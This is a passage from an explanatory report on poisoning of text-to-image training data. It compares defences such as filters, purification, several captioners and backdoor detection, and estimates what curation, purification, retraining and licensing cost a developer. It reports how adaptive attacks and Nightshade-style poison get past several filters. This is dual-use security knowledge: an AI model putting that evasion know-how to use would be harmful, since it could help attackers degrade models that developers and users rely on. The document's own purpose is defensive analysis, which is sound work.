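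Robust training can still help a generator's developer indirectly. Alignment filters and caption-sampling rules both depend on a CLIP model, which an attacker could poison through its own web data, as Carlini and colleagues showed. Robust training makes the filter more reliable, but it does not help against a perturbation that misleads an unpoisoned CLIP model.

### Finding and repairing damage in a finished model

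A developer who has missed poisoned images may discover the problem when a user's prompt for a cat produces a statue. The next step is training data attribution, which aims to identify the training images that most influenced a particular output.

Older methods for finding the training images that influenced an output calculate how that output and each training image would change the model's weights, then compare the two changes at many noise levels. According to *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), this can take almost as much computation as training the model. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) start with a slow method that makes the model unlearn an output, then train a second system to reproduce the slow method's results with a quick search. They report that, on versions of Stable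 Diffusion trained on LAION, these searches take a few seconds and match or outperform methods thousands of times slower.

Neither study appears to have looked for poison. In principle, tracing should work well against adversarial mislabelling, because the search would return statues captioned as cats, and a person would see the error at once. With Nightshade, it would return normal-looking pictures of dogs with correct captions. In both cases, tracing requires that someone first notice the fault and that the developer has kept the training images and captions. Users would quickly complain about faulty images of a common animal, but might take longer to report a fault in images of a rare orchid.

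Other researchers test the finished model for signs of tampering. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) compares the noise a diffusion model predicts at neighbouring steps as it generates an image. The predictions change smoothly for ordinary prompts, but a hidden trigger disrupts them at certain steps. The method detects this disruption and repairs the model, and across five attacks it disabled an average of 98.5% of triggered samples with a slight loss of picture quality.

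That result concerns backdoors, which rely on a secret trigger. A model trained on poisoned images of "cat" has no such trigger, because the ordinary word produces the wrong picture every time. The study's abstract reports no test on this kind of poison.

Developers can also try to remove a concept that a model has already learned. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) divides the methods into two kinds. One kind leaves the model unchanged and blocks unwanted results, as the safety detectors in DALL-E and Midjourney do. The other retrains the model so that it no longer generates the concept. Most retraining methods identify the concept by a keyword, such as a celebrity's name, so they miss the many other ways captions and prompts can describe it.

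Removing a concept from a trained model suits some poisoning attacks better than others. If poison has taught the model to insert a company's logo or a hateful meme, the developer can try to remove it. If poison has made the prompt "cat" produce statues, removing "cat" leaves the model unable to draw cats, and removing statues damages a subject that people also ask for. To restore the correct meaning, the developer has to train the model on clean pictures of cats.

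Further training on random clean data removes poison slowly. The Nightshade paper reports that after a model poisoned with 500 samples was trained on another 200,000 clean pairs drawn at random from LAION-5B, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. If 0.1% of those pairs mentioned the poisoned concept, the model would have received only about 200 correct examples. A developer who knows which concept is damaged would probably do better by selecting clean pictures of it. Otherwise, the surest repair is to return to an earlier copy of the model and train again without the poison.

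### The defences compared

Only the first three types of processing, the four filters, purification and the use of several captioners have been tested against adversarial mislabelling in experiments that included training an image model or measuring the poison in its training data. Unless otherwise noted, the "adaptive attack" column gives each defence's results against an attack designed to defeat it. False positive rates are 5% for adversarial mislabelling and 10% for the Nightshade and dirty-label figures.

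| Defence | Poison removed | Result under adaptive attack | Form of poison covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before captioning | Mislabel success falls to 0% | Mislabel success 89% | Adversarial mislabelling |
| Blur before captioning | Mislabel success falls to 11% | 42%, attack designed for compression | Adversarial mislabelling |
| Noise before captioning | Mislabel success falls to 26% | 63%, attack designed for compression | Adversarial mislabelling |
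| VALD | Detects 91% to 99.9% of perturbed images | Not tested against the full mixture | Perturbed images that mislead captioners |
| Image-quality filter | 6% | Not reported | Adversarial mislabelling |
| Caption-quality filter | 1% | Not reported | Adversarial mislabelling |
| Model-loss filter | 45%; Nightshade 47% | Not reported | Adversarial mislabelling, clean-label |
| Alignment filter | 100%; dirty-label 89%; Nightshade 47% | 6% | Mainly pairs with false captions |
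| Purification (DiffPure) | Mislabel success falls to 1.7% | Not tested with an attack designed for it | Adversarial mislabelling |
| Several captioners | Not reported for the standard attack | Poison success 60% to 84% | Adversarial mislabelling |
| RoCLIP | Attack success falls from 93.75% to 12.5% | Not reported | False captions in CLIP-type models |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Disables 98.5% of triggered samples | Not reported | Backdoors with a trigger |

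## What curation costs a developer

Curation is the work of choosing, captioning and cleaning training images. Poisoning can make it more expensive because a developer may need more computing time, discard clean images along with poisoned ones, accept worse captions, or retrain a model after finding damage. Wu and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders will keep adapting to each other, which will probably lower the quality of training data and raise the cost of developing image models. They measured some of these effects but didn't add up what a developer would pay.

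Suppose a developer has downloaded 100 million images and wants one caption for each. The calculations below use two rental prices for computing:

- $2 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia processor that many developers use for training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives this as the industry trend, within a range of $1.50 to $3.
- $0.33 an hour for an RTX 4090, a gaming card. This is the rate in *Asuka-FM* (2026), which describes how to train an image model on consumer hardware.

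The example leaves out salaries, storage and failed attempts.

### Captioning and screening

At the prices per 1,000 captions that Wu and colleagues reported in 2025, one pass over the dataset would cost:

100,000 × $0.60 = $60,000 (Microsoft)

100,000 × $1.50 = $150,000 (Google)

Providers change their prices, so a developer planning a dataset now would need a new quote. A developer who later switched to a better captioner would have to pay for the whole captioning pass again.

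Running an open model is probably cheaper. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, used LlavaGuard, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to look for unsafe pictures among 7.94 million images. This took about 370 H100-hours, or 0.17 seconds per image. At the same speed, 100 million images would take:

370 × 100 ÷ 7.94 ≈ 4,660 hours, or about $9,300

Generating a detailed caption would take longer than LlavaGuard's safety check of each picture. If it took three times as long, which is a guess, a pass would cost about $28,000, less than half of Microsoft's price. Microsoft's service would be cheaper only if captioning took more than six times as long as the safety check.

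Some defences need more than one caption per image. Adding two more open captioners of the same size would cost another $56,000. VALD, the system that compares altered copies of a picture, is cheaper because it writes extra captions only for suspicious images. If it flagged 5% of the dataset, or 5 million images, writing ten extra captions for each would cost about $14,000, plus the cost of encoding ten copies of every image.

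The two defences that worked best against the standard form of adversarial mislabelling are among the cheapest. Compressing a copy of each image takes far less computing than captioning it. An alignment filter needs only a CLIP score for each image-caption pair, and CLIP models are much smaller than LlavaGuard, so scoring the dataset should cost less than $9,300.

Checking every image with several large models costs more. Friedrich and colleagues later ran three more safety classifiers on their images, and all four on another 1.5 million images. These runs took about 1,500 hours on GB200s, which are newer and faster than H100s. At that speed, running all four on 100 million images would take about 20,000 GB200-hours, or $40,000 even at the H100 price.

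### Clean images lost to a filter

A filter with a 5% false positive rate would discard 5 million clean images from the example dataset:

100,000,000 × 0.05 = 5,000,000

These are cheap to replace if the developer can find more images. To finish with 100 million clean images, the developer would have to start with about 105.3 million. Captioning the extra 5.3 million would cost about $1,500 with the open captioner, $3,200 at Microsoft or $7,900 at Google.

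However, many of the discarded images may have no good replacement, especially if the filter uses model loss and so removes unusual subjects. A developer who discards a photograph of a rare orchid, for example, may not find another.

An alignment filter causes less additional loss because most developers already discard pairs with low CLIP similarity, so they would discard some of the 5 million images even if they weren't worried about poison. Strict hash checks are much more wasteful, since they would have rejected 62% of the available images in the test on Conceptual Captions 3M.

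### A filter that did no measurable harm

Friedrich and colleagues provide evidence that a developer can filter a dataset without making the model worse. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on different versions of their dataset. LlavaGuard had flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images, or 1.2%, as unsafe. The table compares models trained on the full dataset, on the dataset without the flagged images, and on each of two small random samples. A lower FID is better.

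| Training set | Images | FID | CLIP similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7.94 million | 27.9 | 0.260 |
| Flagged images removed | about 7.85 million | 28.1 | 0.261 |
| Random sample | 1 million | 26.3 | 0.260 |
| Random sample | 100,000 | 26.5 | 0.256 |

Removing the flagged images barely changed either score. Friedrich and colleagues called this kind of filtering "effectively free" in an earlier version of the paper, hosted by the German research centre DFKI. The later version describes the loss of quality as negligible.

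Discarding seven-eighths of the images at random also did not worsen FID or CLIP similarity, so a developer with 100 million images could probably lose 5 million without harming average quality. But these scores can miss narrower losses. They were measured on captions of everyday photographs and would hardly change if a model could no longer draw one kind of orchid. When the team used a different set of prompts, the model trained on 100,000 images produced noticeably less varied pictures.

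A poison filter can wrongly remove images of any subject, especially subjects that are rare or hard to caption. The images LlavaGuard wrongly removes as unsafe mostly resemble violence, nudity or weapons, and a developer may be happy to lose them. A poisoner can also design images to pass a known filter, whereas nobody had altered the unsafe images to deceive LlavaGuard.

Partial filtering is also less useful against poison than against unsafe images. In a test by Friedrich and colleagues, removing half of the flagged images achieved more than a third of the reduction in unsafe output that removing all of them did. Judging by the dose test, a filter that cut the poison by 60%, from 125 samples to 50, would undo only about 15% of the damage. To protect the concept, the developer would need a stricter filter, which would usually discard more clean images.

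Friedrich and colleagues also tried a much stricter safety filter, keeping only images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, but they report no quality scores for the resulting model. Nearly all the training images in the main experiment were machine-made. On 1.5 million real web photographs, the same rule would have removed 6.1%, which suggests that false positive rates measured on one collection may not hold for another.

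### The price of purification

Purification is by far the most expensive of the defences that Wu and colleagues tested. DiffPure took more than 26 days to redraw 50,000 images on one TITAN RTX, an older Nvidia card, or about 45 seconds per image. For the example dataset:

100,000,000 × 45 ÷ 3,600 = 1,250,000 GPU-hours

One card would need about 143 years, and a thousand cards would need 52 days. At the rental price of an RTX 4090, the work would cost:

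1,250,000 × $0.33 = $412,500

This estimate is probably too high, because the RTX 4090 is a newer and faster card. If it were three times as fast, the cost would fall to about $137,500. A purifier designed for speed could reduce it further.

A weaker match between images and captions may hurt the developer more than the cost of computing. In the DiffPure test, the average CLIP similarity between an image and its caption fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than 25% of the pairs scored below the usual cut-off of 0.2. With that cut-off, the example developer would lose over 25 million images, five times as many as with a 5% false positive rate.

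A developer who wanted 100 million image-caption pairs after discarding a quarter would have to purify about 133 million images. This would cost up to $550,000, and the captions would still be poorer.

A developer could limit both the expense and the loss of images by purifying only the images that a detector flags. If the detector flagged 5% of the dataset, purification would take 62,500 GPU-hours and cost at most about $21,000. If a quarter of the purified images became unusable, the developer would lose 1.25 million images. But the detector would have to catch poison designed to evade it, and Wu and colleagues did not test detection and purification together.

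### What it costs to train a model again

A developer who finds poison in a finished model may have to repeat the training. The usual figures for training the first Stable Diffusion, 150,000 GPU-hours and $600,000, come from Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. According to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, his team used A100 processors. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, also cites Mostaque but gives a lower figure of about $300,000. Neither account explains the difference.

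Purifying the example dataset would take more than eight times as many GPU-hours as that training run, but this overstates the difference in computation because an A100 is much faster than a TITAN RTX. The highest cost estimate for purification is about two-thirds of the $600,000.

Training has become cheaper since 2022. According to Clark, within months the startup Mosaic had worked out how to train a similar model for $160,000, and later for less than $50,000. Processors have also become faster, and in NVIDIA's own test, an H100 trained Stable Diffusion 1.9 times as fast as an A100. At that ratio, the original training run would take about 79,000 H100-hours and cost $158,000 at $2 an hour.

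Researchers have trained smaller models for far less. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) describes a 1.16-billion-parameter model trained on 37 million real and synthetic images for $1,890. Its developers rented eight H100s for 2.6 days at more than $2 an hour each. *Asuka-FM* lists the training times of several models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and PixelGen-XXL. The paper's dollar totals don't always match its hourly rates, so the table below calculates costs from the training times and the example's prices. It treats the H800, a variant of the H100, as an H100.

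| Model | Parameters | Training time | Cost at the example's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Stable Diffusion | 860 million | 150,000 A100-hours | about $158,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2 billion | over 50,000 H100-hours | over $100,000 |
| PixelGen-XXL | 1.1 billion | 1,152 H800-hours | about $2,300 |
| *Stretching Each Dollar* | 1.16 billion | about 500 H100-hours | about $1,000 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, average per model | mostly 1.2 billion | about 123 H100-hours | about $250 |
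| *Asuka-FM* | 210 million | 149 RTX 4090-hours | $49 |

The cheapest models aren't substitutes for the expensive ones. *Asuka-FM* reports results for images of only 256 by 256 pixels, and Friedrich and colleagues trained their models for an experiment rather than for sale.

The low prices also leave out most of the work on data. A supplement to the conference version of *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025) says the training cost excludes encoding the captions and compressing the images, which the researchers treat as a one-time expense.

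For a developer who trains a model cheaply, preparing the data can cost more than training on it. Friedrich and colleagues used three times as much computing to screen their images once as to train an average model. At the highest estimate, purifying the 37 million images in *Stretching Each Dollar* would cost about $153,000, roughly 80 times what its developers spent on training.

### Small updates and large training runs

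Updates to existing models are the easiest training runs to poison, but also the cheapest to repeat. Wu and colleagues updated models with 12,500 images on one A100, which took 1.2 days for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 9.3 days for FLUX, or about $30 and $235 at the example's prices.

Small datasets also take little time or money to defend. Purifying 12,500 images would take about 156 hours on the TITAN RTX and cost $52 at the gaming card's hourly price. A person spending ten seconds per pair could compare every image with its caption in about 35 hours, which would catch false captions but not Nightshade.

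Training from scratch on hundreds of millions of images costs more to repeat than fine-tuning, but an attacker needs far more poison to affect the resulting model. The developer must find and remove the poison before training again, or the new model will learn the same errors. The search may take more staff time than the training, and customers may have to wait for a working model.

Purifying a whole dataset in advance is hard to justify as insurance against poisoning. It would cost $137,500 to $412,500, and the low end of that range is about what it would cost to repeat the first Stable Diffusion run at current prices. Judged by retraining costs alone, purification is worth paying for only if the developer expects poisoning to seriously damage nearly every training run.

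### Licensed images

A developer can avoid scraping by paying for images. HKU SPACE's *How BRIA AI used distributed training in Amazon SageMaker* describes how BRIA AI trained a model of the Stable Diffusion 2.0 type from scratch on licensed images. Training took under two weeks on 16 machines with eight A100s each, which is at most about 43,000 A100-hours, or $45,000 at the example's prices. The computing cost no more than it would have for scraped images, so the extra cost is mainly the licences.

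A fee of one cent per image would come to $1 million for 100 million images:

100,000,000 × $0.01 = $1,000,000

That is more than twice the highest estimate for purifying the same number of images. A licence would have to cost about 0.4 cents per image to match purification at $412,500, and less than a hundredth of a cent to match an alignment filter at $9,300.

Nightshade's makers hope to push developers towards licensing images. On these figures, cleaning scraped data costs too little to have that effect unless licences are extremely cheap or poison becomes much harder to remove. A company may still prefer licences because they reduce the risk of copyright lawsuits. Licensing also makes it easier to trace a suspicious image to its supplier, though a contributor could upload poisoned images to a licensed collection.

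### Open collections and photographs only

Openly licensed images can be free to use. A chapter of *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the best-known test, CommonCanvas. Its developers assembled about 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse under stated conditions, and added machine-written captions because most of the images lacked suitable text. In human comparisons of their images, the largest model performed about as well as Stable Diffusion 2, although its dataset was less than 3% the size of LAION's. The developers also made training 2.71 times as fast.

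This is the strongest evidence that a developer can match a 2022 model without a huge scrape. It is weaker evidence about current models, which draw readable text and follow long prompts. A smaller dataset also has fewer images of each rare subject, so an attacker who could get poisoned images into it would need fewer of them.

An openly licensed image can still be poisoned. Anyone can publish a perturbed photograph under a Creative Commons licence, and machine captioning exposes the dataset to adversarial mislabelling.

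Open licences also don't solve every copyright problem. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by a CommonCanvas model. The paper says the training images include no copyrighted pictures of Marvel, Disney or Lucasfilm characters, but it also shows images of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse labelled as examples from the dataset. The model may therefore have learned what these characters look like from photographs of costumes or toys.

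Some developers go further and exclude artwork. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a model trained on photographs alone, so that artists can choose whether to add their styles later. Its developers removed images whose captions mentioned art, then images that CLIP matched to words about art. This reduced images containing artwork from 315 to 72 per 10,000.

Excluding artwork would probably remove most pictures treated with Nightshade, since the tool's main users are artists, but it would not remove a perturbed photograph of a statue. *Opt-In Art* estimates that 32.9% of the images in the LAION selection used for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork. If the example dataset were similar, the developer would lose about 33 million images, more than it would lose with purification, and the model would generate paintings poorly.

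### Older copies

Images collected before 2023 predate both Glaze and Nightshade, so a developer who kept a copy from that time faces little risk from either tool. The copy could still contain ordinary false captions, but recaptioning would correct most of them. Storing the copy is a modest expense for a large company.

Downloading an old list of image links again does not give the same protection, and it yields fewer images. Friedrich and colleagues found that only 3,097 of the 3,350 links in Alchemist, a 2025 image dataset, still worked on May 1, 2026, a loss of almost 8%.

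Old images become less useful as the world changes. A model trained only on pictures from 2022 can't draw a car or a celebrity that first appeared in 2025. Developers can add newer images and screen only those, which costs less than screening the whole dataset but leaves the newest subjects most exposed to poisoning.

### Costs that developers would pay anyway

Developers had reasons to curate their data before poisoning became a concern. Anyscale, which sells software for large computing jobs, says many organisations train their own models on carefully chosen data because public datasets may contain bias, illegal material or copyrighted work. Developers of image models also filter for quality. The same filter can serve several of these purposes, so not all of its cost can be attributed to poisoning.

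The table lists the main steps in curating 100 million images and why a developer might take each one even without a threat of poisoning. The lower captioning figure is based on using the open captioner.

| Step | Computing cost or fee | Clean images lost | Reason other than poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caption per image | $28,000 to $150,000 | None | More accurate captions |
| Alignment filter, 5% false positives | Under $9,300 | 5 million | Fewer mismatched pairs |
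| Two more open captioners | About $56,000 | None | More varied captions |
| VALD, 5% of images flagged | $14,000, plus encoding the copies | None | Little |
| Purification of every image | $137,500 to $412,500 | Over 25 million | Little |

The extra cost of poisoning depends mostly on how capable an attacker the developer expects. A developer who already captions and filters the dataset could stop the standard form of adversarial mislabelling by compressing images before captioning, which would cost almost nothing. A developer who feared a better-prepared attacker might add two captioners and purify every image, which would cost about $194,000 to $469,000 and lose more than a quarter of the data.

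These sums don't include staff, who may cost more than the computing. The Decoder suggests that research staff and the collection and maintenance of data are the main costs of developing image models. Two engineers studying new attacks and updating detectors for a year could easily cost as much as purifying the example dataset. Their work would have to continue as attackers changed their methods, while a developer buys most of the computing once per dataset.

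Wu and colleagues' claim about rising costs is most convincing on this point, but they infer the higher cost of development from how the defences performed in their experiments. They cite no developer's spending to counter poisoning, before or after the attacks became public, and did not test whether a company would pay for purification rather than accept some risk.

Testing directly whether poisoning raises a developer's costs would require accounts that separate spending on defenses against poisoning from spending on quality, copyright and illegal content. The accounts would also have to include the cost of any model the developer had to retrain. They might show extra spending even if nobody had poisoned the dataset, because a company may pay for protection against an attack that never happens. An attacker can create fear of an attack very cheaply because lapsed domains cost little.
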